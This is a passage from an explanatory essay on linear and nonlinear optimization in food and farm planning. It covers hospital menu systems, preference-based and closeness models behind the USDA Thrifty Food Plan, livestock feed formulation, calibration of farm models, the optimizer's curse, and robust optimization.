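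Choosing whole dishes is harder than choosing quantities, and an exact solution would have taken too long for daily use. Balintfy's program instead started with the cheapest permitted dish for each course, which usually left the day's menu short of some nutrient. It then swapped dishes within a course, choosing the swap that supplied the missing nutrient at the least extra cost. Once no nutrient was short, it looked for swaps that lowered the cost and kept the menu adequate. A dietitian could then type in a change, such as fish on Friday, and the program would adjust the other dishes if the change left a nutrient short. Andrew Vazsonyi, the friend who drew the cartoon of Dantzig's diet, had suggested this feature.

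Locks reported that Balintfy's later system, Computer Assisted Menu Planning, saved 9 to 34 per cent of raw food costs, citing a 1972 study by Gelpi, Balintfy and colleagues. In an early test, Balintfy calculated such a saving by comparing two weeks of a hospital's own menus with two weeks of the computer's menus. Excluding bread and drinks, the ingredients cost 82.86 cents a day on the hospital's menus and 58.55 cents on the computer's, a saving of 29 per cent. The hospital's menus were short of calories or B vitamins on six of the 14 days, while the computer's menus never were.

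This comparison covers only ingredients and leaves out the labour of cooking, the work of entering several hundred recipes, and the food that patients leave on their plates. A cheaper menu saves less than it seems to if patients eat less of it.

Planning with dishes instead of ingredients seemed so different that a note in a management journal, *Is the "Diet Problem" Identical to the "Menu Planning Problem"?*, proposed keeping the name "diet problem" for animal feed. It argued that feed blending is simpler and has complete and reliable data, whereas menus for people involve psychology and the running of a kitchen.

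Balintfy's system still looked for the cheapest sequence of menus that met rules on nutrition, structure, variety and which dishes go together, as *A Mathematical Programming System for Food Management Applications* (1975) describes. Within those rules, it did not favor dishes that patients liked more. According to *The Evolution of the Diet Model in Managing Food Systems*, researchers spent the two decades after the 1960s finding ways to include preferences.

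### Liking that declines with repetition

In *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* (1979), Balintfy made food preference the objective. He treated a person's liking for a food as a function of how often they eat it and how much they eat in a fixed period. Researchers can estimate the function's coefficients from people's ratings or purchases, then maximize total preference while staying within a food budget and meeting nutrient requirements.

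A quadratic function is a simple way to write this. If someone eats food j xⱼ times a month, its score is aⱼxⱼ − ½bⱼxⱼ². One more serving adds about aⱼ − bⱼxⱼ, so aⱼ measures how welcome the food is at first and bⱼ how quickly the person tires of it. With a monthly budget of M, the program is to

maximize (a₁x₁ − ½b₁x₁²) + … + (aₙxₙ − ½bₙxₙ²)

subject to c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ M,

with the usual minimum for each nutrient and no negative quantities.

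Suppose a serving of beans costs $1, a serving of chicken costs $3, and the budget is $50. The first serving of beans adds 8 points of liking, and each further serving adds 0.2 less than the one before. The first serving of chicken adds 18 points, and each further serving adds 0.6 less. If liking never declined, beans would provide 8 points per dollar and chicken 6, so the optimum would be 50 servings of beans. With the decline, the optimum is 20 servings of beans and 10 of chicken. At that point another dollar adds 4 points whether it is spent on beans or chicken, since 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 and (18 − 0.6 × 10) ÷ 3 = 4. The mixed diet scores 270 points, compared with 150 for 50 servings of beans.

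A mixture can be the only optimum even though the model caps neither food, because the objective no longer changes at a constant rate along an edge. The result about vertices assumed that constant rate. Price changes also have gradual effects. If chicken rises to $3.30, the best diet moves to about 20.8 servings of beans and 8.9 of chicken, whereas a one-calorie difference could remove all the broth from Smith's diet.

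Balintfy used the model to define a poverty standard. Suppose that a serving of beans has 450 calories and a serving of chicken 300, and that the two foods together must supply 12,000 calories a month. A person with $40 would like to buy 17.5 servings of beans and 7.5 of chicken, but that is 1,875 calories too few. They have to replace some chicken with beans, and end up with about 22.9 servings of beans and 5.7 of chicken. With $50, the diet they like best contains exactly 12,000 calories, so they no longer have to give up anything to meet the requirement. Balintfy called the budget at which this happens the cost of decent subsistence. At that budget, the shadow price of calories, measured in liking, falls to zero.

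The same calories would cost $26.67 under Stigler's method, all of it spent on beans. The difference of $23.33 is a kind of Stigler gap, but it comes from a person's ratings instead of a modeller's caps.

If relief payments depended on this figure, people with expensive tastes would be entitled to more money. For example, the person's cost of decent subsistence would be $57 if their liking for chicken started at 21 points instead of 18. People who knew this would have a reason to exaggerate their ratings. Averaging the ratings reduces the problem, but if half the population loves fish and the other half won't eat it, the average rating is moderate, and the model may put fish on everyone's menu.

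The figure also depends strongly on the nutritional standard. In the example, raising the calorie requirement by 10 per cent raises the cost of decent subsistence by 13 per cent, to $56.40. Balintfy found that the cost was markedly sensitive to the standard when he made approximate calculations with US food data from two periods a decade apart. The cost rose slightly faster than food prices between those periods.

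The best diet also depends on how the modeller divides the list of foods. Suppose the list has navy beans and pinto beans as separate foods, each with the same price and the same declining score as the beans above. The best diet then has 16 servings of each and only 6 of chicken. The person eats 32 servings of beans instead of 20 because the model assumes that someone tired of navy beans would enjoy pinto beans as much as ever. Extra terms for pairs of similar foods could correct this, but somebody would have to estimate them. Even without such terms, Locks's 392 foods would need 784 coefficients, all of which could change as people's tastes did.

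### Staying close to the usual diet

Many modellers avoid asking people what they like and start from what they eat. Let tⱼ be the usual quantity of food j and wⱼ a weight for its importance. A minimum-deviation model meets the nutrient and cost limits while it minimizes either

w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − tₙ)²

or

w₁|x₁ − t₁| + … + wₙ|xₙ − tₙ|.

Suppose a man usually eats four slices of bread and one serving of beans a day. A slice has 2 grams of fibre and a serving of beans has 6, so he gets 14 grams, but he needs 24. With equal weights, the first formula gives him 4.5 slices and 2.5 servings of beans. The second leaves the bread at four slices and raises the beans to about 2.7 servings.

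The version with absolute differences is still a linear program. Each change is an increase pⱼ minus a decrease qⱼ, both nonnegative, and the program minimizes the weighted sum of the increases and decreases. Some optimum is again a vertex, but a vertex now has few changes rather than few foods. With fibre as the only binding constraint, only the beans change, and if the man also ate thirty other foods, they could all stay the same. This is an advantage over minimizing cost, which drops every food that isn't needed.

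The advantage depends on the budget. In an example that uses squared differences, a slice of bread costs 10 cents and a serving of beans costs 40 cents.

| Daily budget | Slices of bread | Servings of beans |
|---|---|---|
| $1.45 or more | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| $1.30 | 9 | 1 |
| $1.20 | 12 | 0 |
| Less than $1.20 | No solution | No solution |

The cheapest way to get 24 grams of fibre is 12 slices of bread for $1.20. If the budget is exactly $1.20, no other diet is feasible, so the feasible diet closest to what the man usually eats is also the cheapest. When the budget is near the minimum cost, a closeness model therefore gives nearly the same diet as Stigler's model, whatever he usually eats.

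### The formula in the Thrifty Food Plan

The US government uses a closeness model to set food aid. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes four food plans, and the cheapest is the Thrifty Food Plan. Its cost each June for a family of four determines the maximum benefit in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps. USDA introduced the plan in 1975 and revised it in 1983, 1999, 2006 and 2021, using an optimization model each time.

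Babb, Knudsen and Robeson (2019), in *A critique of the objective function utilized in calculating the Thrifty Food Plan*, examined the model of 2006. It had 58 food groups and a separate calculation for each age and sex. The constraints were a budget, upper and lower limits on 19 nutrients, eight limits on calories, and 13 requirements from the official food pyramid. The objective was to minimize

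w₁(ln t₁ − ln x₁)² + … + wₙ(ln tₙ − ln xₙ)²,

where wⱼ is the share of usual food spending that goes to group j.

The logarithms make the penalty depend on ratios, so halving the amount of a food is penalized as much as doubling it. They also rule out quantities of zero, so the plan for infants had to include some coffee and tea.

USDA staff gave different reasons for the logarithms. Kenneth Hanson, who described the model for USDA's economists in 2006, explained that the formula was supposed to penalize cuts in a food more than increases. Peter Basiotis, who supervised the 2006 revision, told Babb and colleagues that the logarithms put the quantities on a similar scale, because drinks weigh so much more than solid food that the computation might otherwise fail. Hanson concluded that the objective was "not accomplishing what it was specified to do" and recommended reconsidering it.

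The weights also penalize large increases in rarely eaten foods too lightly, because those foods make up a tiny share of people's spending. Women aged 20 to 50 usually ate 34 grams of refined rice and pasta a day and 6 grams of the whole-grain kinds. If the two cost the same per gram, raising the refined kinds to 218 grams adds a penalty proportional to 34 × (ln(218/34))², or about 117. Raising the whole-grain kinds to 218 grams adds only 6 × (ln(218/6))², or about 77, although this is a larger increase in a less familiar food. USDA's solution contained 218 grams of whole-grain rice and pasta, 36 times the usual amount.

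### Four versions of "close"

Babb and colleagues solved the same problem with three other objectives, using squared, absolute and proportional differences. The table shows grams a day for women aged 20 to 50, with some of the 58 groups added together. The table omits proportional differences because they gave almost exactly the same diet for these women as absolute differences.

| | Usual diet | USDA's formula | Squared differences | Absolute differences |
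|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk and milk products, including cheese | 187 | 715 | 684 | 705 |
| Eggs | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meat, poultry and fish, including mixed dishes | 205 | 143 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole-grain rice and pasta | 6 | 218 | 0 | 9 |
| Whole-grain bread | 1 | 30 | 136 | 120 |
| Coffee | 417 | 44 | 208 | 50 |
| Sugared soft drinks | 669 | 1 | 80 | 0 |

None of these diets is as extreme as Dantzig's, because food groups and nutrients have upper as well as lower limits. But all of them are odd, with nearly four times the usual amount of milk products, almost all of it liquid milk, and no eggs or cheese. Changing the formula hardly affects the amount of milk, so the constraints must be responsible for it. Babb and colleagues attribute it to milk being fortified with vitamins and minerals and kept cheap by government subsidies. They also point out that this much milk is unsuitable for anyone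 with lactose intolerance.

By their measures, the diet based on squared differences is closer to what women ate than the USDA's is. The typical error (the root of the mean squared difference) falls from 144 grams per food group to 129. But nearly all of this improvement comes from coffee, soft drinks and low-fat milk, which weigh so much that they dominate the measure. A diet without any meat, fish or eggs therefore counts as closer to normal than one with 143 grams of meat and fish, partly because it leaves women more coffee. Dantzig had subtracted the weight of the water in each food to avoid a similar distortion.

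Babb and colleagues did not propose that anyone eat these diets, and they acknowledged that no objective criterion determines which changes to a diet are acceptable. Their results are still good evidence that "closeness" can be a poor proxy for acceptability. The models found diets that met every requirement and were near the usual one by the chosen measure, but few of the women would have recognized them as similar to their own.

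Starting from current diets also keeps their faults. The recommended maximum for sodium was 2,300 milligrams a day, and only women aged 51 to 70 consumed less than that among the groups Babb and colleagues studied. For the other groups, the model had no feasible solution with this limit, so USDA used current consumption as the maximum. USDA's model, unlike Dantzig's, limited salt, but for most people the limit only kept the plan from being saltier than their existing diet.

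### The 2021 revision

For the 2021 revision, USDA measured how close the plan was to the average diet of Americans who already ate healthily. Tufts University (2025) explains that a smaller distance may mean a more familiar diet and perhaps a more preferred one. With healthy eaters as the reference, the plan inherits fewer dietary faults. But the plan is meant for low-income families, and healthy eaters may differ from them in income, kitchens and time to cook, so their habits are weaker evidence of what these families would like.

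Earlier revisions had kept the plan's inflation-adjusted cost constant. This time USDA raised the cost target until the model had a feasible solution, which led to an average increase of 21 per cent in the maximum SNAP benefit. In the bread example, this is like starting with a budget below $1.20 and raising it until some diet is feasible. The first feasible diet is the cheapest one, and what people usually eat has almost no influence on it.

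USDA published the code and data with *Thrifty Food Plan, 2021*, so other researchers could check how much the objective mattered. In *Variations on the Thrifty Food Plan*, Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025) replicated the model and found that its diets used only 29 of 97 food categories and differed greatly from what people ate. The limits on cost and food groups affected the results more than the closeness objective did. The cost limit had the strongest effect, followed by a calorie limit, the vitamin E requirement and some food-group rules, such as the one for dairy. The cost target would have to rise to bring the diet closer to current habits, but it could fall if the dairy rule were weaker.

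### Alternatives to the official model

In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that USDA examine other ways of calculating the plan. USDA hired the research company Mathematica, which convened a panel of experts. Jones, Gola and Bardin (2024) reported in *Alternative Approaches for Reevaluating the Thrifty Food Plan* that the panel preferred finding families who already buy healthy food and basing the plan on what they spend. Its second choice was to revise the existing optimization model, which panelists thought worked well in practice. The panel also suggested asking nutritionists to write menus, or using an economic model of what people like to buy.

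Bardin, Kranker and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility Assessment of Alternative Approaches for Reevaluating the Thrifty Food Plan*, tried each alternative. The purchase records contained too few families who both matched the legal definition of the reference family and bought a healthy enough diet, so they could not give a reliable cost. The other two methods produced these daily costs for a family of four in June 2021 dollars:

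| Method | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| USDA's 2021 model | $27.60 |
| Maximizing preference, estimated from household data | $27.66 |
| Menus written by nutritionists | $44.73 |

The second method is close to what Balintfy proposed in 1979, since it maximizes preference subject to limits on cost and nutrition. It gave nearly the same cost as the closeness model, and its mix of foods did not differ meaningfully. This is again probably because such a low cost leaves few feasible diets to choose from. If so, better preference data would not change the plan much unless the budget also rose.

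The nutritionists' menus cost about 60 per cent more, a difference of $17.13 a day. Taste does not explain all of that difference, because the nutritionists wrote their menus largely by hand and did not search for the cheapest adequate combination. But they could allow for things the optimization model does not measure well, such as cooking time and whether the foods make a meal.

In 2025 Congress passed a law that forbids USDA to revise the plan before October 2027 and bars later revisions from raising its inflation-adjusted cost. Bardin and colleagues observe that this changes the question from how much a healthy diet costs to whether a fixed amount can buy one. If new dietary advice is more demanding, or if the prices of healthy foods rise faster than general inflation, the model could have no feasible solution. USDA would then have to relax a nutritional rule, as it did with sodium, or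 accept a diet even further from what people eat.

As of August 2026, USDA had commissioned studies of household food waste and of how to define and measure convenience and variety in the plan.

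## Extreme farm plans and the selection of data errors

Computed menus for people needed dozens of rules before anyone would eat them, but the same calculation worked for cattle almost at once. In 1951 Frederick Waugh, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, used linear programming to find the cheapest feed that met a dairy cow's requirements. This is Stigler's problem with ingredients such as corn, oats and linseed meal in place of foods. IBM's manual *Linear Programming Feed Manufacturing* dates the commercial importance of linear programming to the early 1950s. The benefits it lists for a feed company include cheaper formulas, uniform quality and a way to test how sensitive a formula is to ingredient prices. By 1959 the problem was so familiar that Brigham's letter *A Classroom Example of Linear Programming* offered it as teaching material and claimed no theoretical interest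 for it.

### Why feed mixing worked

A cow can eat the same feed every day, so a formula with only a few ingredients is no drawback. The mill grinds and presses the ingredients into uniform pellets, so the cow can't leave the ones she dislikes. The company buys in bulk and can test a delivery for protein instead of relying on a printed table. If the formula is wrong, the farmer sees it in milk yield or weight gain within weeks. The objective is also close to what the company wants, because a cheaper feed that gives the same milk is better business, whereas Dantzig had no comparably close measure of fullness.

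Feed formulas can still go wrong in the same way as Dantzig's diet. Feed tables usually calculate protein by multiplying a feed's nitrogen content by 6.25. Urea, an industrial chemical, contains no protein, but its nitrogen gives it a protein figure of about 281 per cent. Microbes in a cow's stomach can turn some urea into protein, but too much urea poisons the cow. Suppose a feed must contain 16 per cent protein by this measure. Corn has 9 per cent and costs $200 a tonne, soybean meal has 44 per cent and costs $400, and urea costs $500.

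| Condition | Corn | Soybean meal | Urea | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No urea | 80% | 20% | 0 | $240 |
| Urea without a cap | 97.4% | 0 | 2.6% | $208 |
| At most 1% urea | 86.8% | 12.2% | 1% | $227 |

The cap costs about $20 a tonne. It resembles Dantzig's limit on bouillon, but it is based on experience with cattle rather than a single breakfast, and it limits the harmful substance directly. Someone still has to know that the cap is necessary. In *A Classroom Example of Linear Programming (Lesson Number 2)*, Jewell (1960) replied to Brigham by describing his experience of blending dairy pellets, including some "traps for the unwary novice".

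### Whole regions under one crop

Economists also used linear programming to model farms and farming regions. The quantities are acres of each crop, the objective is profit, and the constraints are limits on land, labour or water. Suppose farmers in a region plant 60 of its 100 acres with corn and 40 with wheat. An acre of corn brings in $500 and costs $300, a margin of $200. An acre of wheat has a margin of $120. If land is the only limit, the most profitable plan is to plant all 100 acres with corn.

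By the vertex argument, some optimal plan has no more crops than binding constraints. A model of a whole region with three scarce resources can therefore assign all the region's land to three crops. Real farmers grow a mixture for reasons that such a model omits. Soils differ from field to field, crops do better in rotation, a second crop spreads the harvest work, and a farmer with two crops is less exposed to a low price for one of them. If a large region planted only corn, the price of corn might fall.

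The model is equally poor at predicting how farmers respond to prices. If the margin on wheat rises from $120 to $199, the computed plan does not change. At $201, all 100 acres switch to wheat. A government using this model would expect a wheat subsidy either to have no effect or to convert all the land to wheat.

### Limits on year-to-year change

James Henderson in 1959 and Richard Day in 1963 dealt with this by limiting how far each crop's acreage could move from the previous year's. Write xₜ for the acreage of a crop in year t. The model adds

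(1 − β)xₜ₋₁ ≤ xₜ ≤ (1 + γ)xₜ₋₁,

where β and γ are the largest proportional decrease and increase allowed. Modellers could estimate them from past changes in acreage. The limits stand for farmers' caution and for the time it takes to acquire new machinery and skills. Day solved his model one year at a time, with each year's solution as the starting point for the next.

With limits of 10 per cent either way, the region in the example must keep at least 36 acres of wheat, and the best plan is 64 acres of corn and 36 of wheat. This plan looks far more realistic, but it is the same whether wheat earns $20 an acre or $199. Profit determines only which crop expands, because the modeller's 10 per cent limit fixes the amount. If wheat becomes slightly more profitable than corn, the plan switches to 44 acres of wheat.

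Critics therefore objected that the limits largely determine the answer. In a region with ten crops and one binding limit on land, nine crops would usually be at a limit and the other would take the remaining land. The limits also only delay specialization. If prices stay the same, the model cuts wheat by a tenth each year, from 40 acres to about 14 after ten years.

Henderson and Day could defend the limits by pointing out that farmers do change their plans slowly. This is a better defence than the modellers of palatable diets had for a cap on bananas, because acreage records show how quickly farmers have changed their plans. However, the fastest change in the past may be a poor guide to how farmers would respond to a large new subsidy, and that is the response a government would want to predict.

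### Positive mathematical programming

Howitt's *Positive Mathematical Programming* (1995) removed the need for such limits. Economists had used versions of the method since the 1980s, and Howitt set out the general case. "Positive" means that the model should describe what farmers do. Howitt reasoned that farmers' choice of 60 acres of corn reflects costs that the accounts leave out. If corn really earned $200 on every acre and wheat $120, they would have planted more corn. So the last acre of corn must cost more than the average acre.

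The first step is to solve the linear program with the acreage held down to what farmers planted. The added constraints are

corn ≤ 60 + ε and wheat ≤ 40 + ε,

where ε is a very small number such as 0.01. The solution is 60.01 acres of corn and 39.99 of wheat. An extra acre of land would go to wheat, so the shadow price of land is $120. An extra acre allowed for corn would replace an acre of wheat, so the shadow price of the limit on corn is 200 − 120 = $80. The limit on wheat isn't binding and has a shadow price of zero.

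Without the ε, the two crop limits add up to exactly 100 acres, and the solver could value land at zero and attribute all the profit to the crop limits. *Cost function and positive mathematical programming* notes that a badly chosen ε can also give a scarce resource a shadow price of zero, and that modellers usually find a suitable ε by trial and error.

The second step uses the $80 to make the cost of corn rise with acreage. If one more acre of corn costs p + qx when x acres are already in corn, the average cost of the first 60 acres is p + 30q, which must equal the recorded $300. The cost of the last acre is p + 60q, which must equal 300 + 80 = $380. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 30q = 80, so q is about 2.67 and p is 220. The first acre of corn now costs $220 and the sixtieth about $380, while the cost of wheat per acre stays constant.

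The last step removes the limits on acreage and solves again. Corn expands until its last acre earns no more than wheat:

500 − 220 − 2.67x = 120,

which gives x = 60. The model reproduces the observed 60 acres of corn and 40 of wheat with no cap on either. It also gives the same total profit of $16,800 and the same $120 for land. If the margin on wheat rises by $16, corn falls to 54 acres and wheat rises to 46. As in Balintfy's model of declining preference, a curved objective has produced a mixture and a gradual response.

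The method guarantees an exact match, so the match is not evidence that the response is right. A single year's acreage shows where farmers stopped but not how steeply costs rise before that point. We could equally assume that corn costs $300 on the first acre, rising to $380 on the last. Or suppose land in the region rents for $90 an acre, while the model values it at $120. If we use the $90 rent instead, corn has an unexplained gap of $110 and wheat has one of $30, so both crops need rising costs. Each version reproduces the observed acreage but gives a different response.

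| Model | Acres of wheat | Acres of wheat after its margin rises by $16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 0 | 0 |
| Linear program with 10% limits | 36 | 36 |
| Rising corn cost, from $220 to $380 | 40 | 46 |
| Rising corn cost, from $300 to $380 | 40 | 52 |
| Rising costs for both crops, land at $90 | 40 | 43 |

The predicted increase in wheat ranges from 3 acres to 12, although every version with rising costs fits the data perfectly. In *Primal/Dual Positive Math Programming*, Preckel, Harrington and Dubman (2002) pointed out a potential ambiguity in Howitt's procedure that affects policy evaluations. Their procedure lets the modeller specify shadow prices as well as quantities, so the calibration could include a known land rent, for instance. Data from several years, or separate estimates of how farmers respond to prices, would narrow the range further.

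The unexplained $80 also includes any mistakes in the accounts. If the true cost of corn were $350 an acre instead of $300, $50 of the $80 would be a bookkeeping error, and the model would treat it as a feature of the land. Such errors matter more for advice than for predictions near current conditions. Howitt's method assumes that farmers are already doing what is best for them, which may be reasonable for a business that has survived for years. A model calibrated the same way to Dantzig's own meals would have recommended his usual diet, even though his doctor had told him to change it.

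### Why the best-looking item is often a mistake

In an ordinary linear program, an error in the accounts can decide the whole plan. If corn's true margin were $110 but was recorded as $200, the plan would assign all 100 acres to corn, the less profitable crop. Understating the margin of a crop already excluded from the plan would not change the plan. Maximizing the recorded margin therefore favours crops with overstated margins, just as Dantzig's search for the most dry weight selected vinegar, which had no recorded water content.

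This happens even when the data contain no blunders. Suppose 500 items are equally good, and the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that any one item is overrated by more than 3 is about 1 in 740, but the chance that at least one of the 500 is overrated by that much is about one-half. On average, the best-looking item is overrated by about 3.0. With Stigler's 77 foods, that average would be about 2.4. A longer list gives the optimizer more real choices, but also more chances to pick an item because its estimate is too high.

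In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse. Even when each estimate is right on average, the estimate for whichever alternative comes out on top is too optimistic on average. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three equally good alternatives, where the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for 30 alternatives.

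Real alternatives are seldom equally good, and differences between them weaken the effect, though less quickly than the original paper reported. *Correction to* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that an error in the simulation had made the expected disappointment too small. The table gives its figures for three alternatives whose true values are evenly spaced, with the spacing and disappointment in standard deviations of the estimation error.

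| Spacing between true values | Disappointment, original | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a spacing of 1, the decision maker picks the best alternative almost three times out of four but still overestimates its value by half a standard deviation on average.

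### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule, and only then choose. In the simplest case, the true values have a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate V has an error variance of σ². The corrected estimate is

m + [τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m).

The fraction in brackets is always less than 1, so the correction pulls every estimate towards the mean, and it pulls unreliable estimates further. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction makes the forecast more modest but does not change their order. If some are less reliable than others, a different alternative can rank first.

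In an example from a reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, one box is labelled 50 and contains exactly 50 gold coins. Nine other boxes are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but each label differs from the true number by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The box labelled 60 looks best. The nine labels have an average of 48.6 and a variance of about 72, of which the dice alone would produce 66.5. The true numbers therefore probably differ little, with a variance τ² of only about 5. The corrected estimate for the box labelled 60 is 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4, or about 49, so the box labelled 50 is the better choice. Each of the nine boxes in fact contained 45 coins.

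The correction needs a believable distribution of true values, and another commenter objected that it is often unclear which one to use. For the nine boxes, it can be estimated from the boxes themselves, since they all come from one process. A company that runs many similar experiments can do much the same. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a correction of this kind reduced bias more than existing methods did, both in simulations and in evaluations at Meta Platforms, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. There is little dispute about the statistical idea itself. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a similar paper co-written by the blogger, which appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's and also used hierarchical Bayesian methods, but received only three citations in 20 years.

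The formula would not have corrected the vinegar error. If Dantzig had believed that foods average 0.25 grams of dry weight per calorie, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that his table was accurate to about 0.02, vinegar's score would have fallen only from 5.00 to 4.8. This is because the formula assumes that every entry in the table is equally accurate. To catch the error, he would have needed to allow for occasional gross mistakes, such as the missing water figure, as well as small measurement errors. A score 20 times the normal one would then almost certainly be wrong. A simpler precaution is to check the items at the top of the list before using them, as Anne did.

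### Small errors in the constraints

Overestimating the objective makes a plan's result disappointing, but errors in the constraints can make the plan impossible to carry out. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how common this is with 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection that researchers use to test solvers. They treated coefficients such as 8.598819 as uncertain, because nobody could measure them to seven digits, and simple numbers such as 1 or ½ as exact. They solved each problem, changed the uncertain coefficients in the inequality constraints at random by up to 0.01 per cent, and checked whether the original solution still met the constraints.

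In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution violated some constraint by more than 50 per cent of its required value. (The MOSEK solver's manual, in *Robust linear Optimization*, gives the total as 94.) The count is approximate because Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had to guess which coefficients were measurements. But an error of one part in ten thousand is far smaller than most errors in a nutrient table.

One constraint in a problem called PILOT4, with 1,000 variables, shows how so small an error can do so much damage. It requires a certain total to be at least 23.4. At the optimum, this total is the difference between two quantities of about 105,000, and it equals 23.4 exactly. If the coefficients behind one of those quantities are all wrong by 0.1 per cent in the same direction, the total changes by about 105, or 4.5 times the required value. With independent random errors of up to 0.1 per cent,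 the plan violated the constraint half the time, and 18 per cent of the time it fell short by more than one and a half times the requirement. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, give the figure of 4.5 times for errors of 0.01 per cent, but by this arithmetic it belongs to 0.1 per cent.)

Binding constraints are common in linear programming because some optimal plan lies at a vertex, where constraints are met exactly. If the errors in the data are symmetrical, a plan that exactly meets a requirement on paper has about an even chance of missing it in practice. Stigler's diet had no margin for error in the vitamin C content of cabbage, although any shortfall would at least have been proportional to the error.

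### Robust optimization and its cost

Robust optimization replaces each uncertain constraint with a stricter one, which must hold for every value of the data in a chosen range. If the amount of nutrient i in food j could be lower than its listed value by δᵢⱼ, the requirement becomes

(aᵢ₁ − δᵢ₁)x₁ + … + (aᵢₙ − δᵢₙ)xₙ ≥ bᵢ.

For a diet, this only means entering pessimistic nutrient figures, and the problem is still a linear program. If every nutrient figure in Paul Smith's example of broth and pecans might be 10 per cent too high, the safe diet has 11.1 cups of broth and 111 pecans, with 2,878 calories, 11 per cent more than before. A. L. Soyster had proposed this kind of protection in 1973, but other researchers found it too cautious because it assumes that all the errors are unfavourable at once.

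Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's alternative allows for errors that partly cancel. If σⱼ is the standard deviation of the error for food j, the constraint becomes

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ − Ω√(σ₁²x₁² + … + σₙ²xₙ²) ≥ b,

where a larger Ω gives more protection. The square root makes this a curved constraint, so the problem is no longer a linear program, but solvers can still handle it efficiently.

This constraint makes variety useful even without a rule about taste. Suppose a diet needs 10 units of a vitamin, and several vegetables each supply 1 unit per dollar with an independent error of 0.2. Without errors, any vegetable or mixture would meet the requirement for $10. With Ω at 2, which leaves about a 2 per cent chance of a shortfall if the errors are normal, a single vegetable costs $16.67, an equal mixture of two costs $13.94, and an equal mixture of ten costs $11.45. The saving depends on the errors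 being independent. If one laboratory method overstated the vitamin in all ten vegetables, the mixture would give much less protection.

For the NETLIB problems, robust solutions that could withstand errors of 0.1 per cent never worsened the objective by more than 1 per cent. Those problems must therefore have had other plans that were nearly as good and far less fragile, much as Locks's model had many diets that cost almost the same.

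Data errors can do much more damage than this. In their 2002 article, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna of 40 rings that should respond evenly to signals from one range of directions and as little as possible to signals from another. The table shows its strongest response in the unwanted directions, on a scale where the response in the wanted directions should be between 0.9 and 1. The errors are random deviations in how strongly each ring's signal is amplified, and the ranges come from samples of 100.

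| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, errors partly cancel | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Robust, worst case | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

Nobody could build the ordinary optimum accurately enough to achieve its calculated response of 0.018, so it is not a real alternative to the robust designs, even though their calculated responses are between three and a half and six times worse. Of the two robust designs, the more cautious one has a response about 70 per cent higher and gains little in return, because both still worked with errors 20 times larger than they were designed for.

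Robust optimization protects only against errors within the chosen range. Dantzig's figure for vinegar's water content was wrong by about 95 percentage points. If he had allowed for an error that large in every food, the worst-case dry weight of almost everything on his list would have been close to zero, and bran would have scored about the same as parsnips. Robust optimization also would not have limited the bouillon, because it can only make existing constraints stricter, and his model had no constraint on salt.

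## Least-cost diets in food policy, 2001 to 2026

In *Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited* (2001), Garille and Gass solved Stigler's problem again, using his 77 foods but newer prices, nutrient tables and dietary allowances. They took the prices from a supermarket chain around Washington in April 1998, because official statistics covered only 30 of the foods. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) gives the cheapest diets they found for adults aged 25 to 50.

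| Amount per day | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 1.31 cups | 1.13 cups |
| Rolled oats | 1.32 cups | 1.61 cups |
| Milk | 16 fl oz | 16.7 fl oz |
| Peanut butter | 3.86 tbsp | 3.31 tbsp |
| Lard | 7.28 tbsp | 2.59 tbsp |
| Pork and beans | 0.53 cup | 0.30 cup |
| Shredded cabbage | 0.71 cup | 0.56 cup |
| Bananas | 1.77 | 1.2 |
| Oranges | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Carrots | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Potatoes | 0.39 | 0.38 |
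| Beef liver | 0.011 oz | 0.007 oz |
| Cost per year | $651.27 | $535.27 |

These diets look more like food than the clerks' flour, dried beans, cabbage, spinach and liver. They contain twelve foods instead of five, so at least twelve requirements must have been binding, assuming that the model had no caps on single foods. (INFORMS counts potatoes among the foods that these diets share with the 1945 study, but neither Stigler's diets nor the clerks' contained any.)

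Still, no cook would follow these diets. The man's includes over 800 calories of lard a day, one orange every twelve days and about four ounces of liver a year. Both diets also exceed the upper limit for manganese and have too little copper and polyunsaturated fat, and the man's has too little carbohydrate. Garille and Gass presumably left these limits out of the model and checked them afterwards, since a correct solution satisfies every constraint in its model.

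Garille and Gass judged that Stigler's model described his situation faithfully but that its solution had almost no validity. The model was a sound way to find a minimum cost, but nobody could plan meals from the result. Gass told INFORMS that a minimum-cost diet serves as a baseline for government funding and school lunches.

### Limits on both sides

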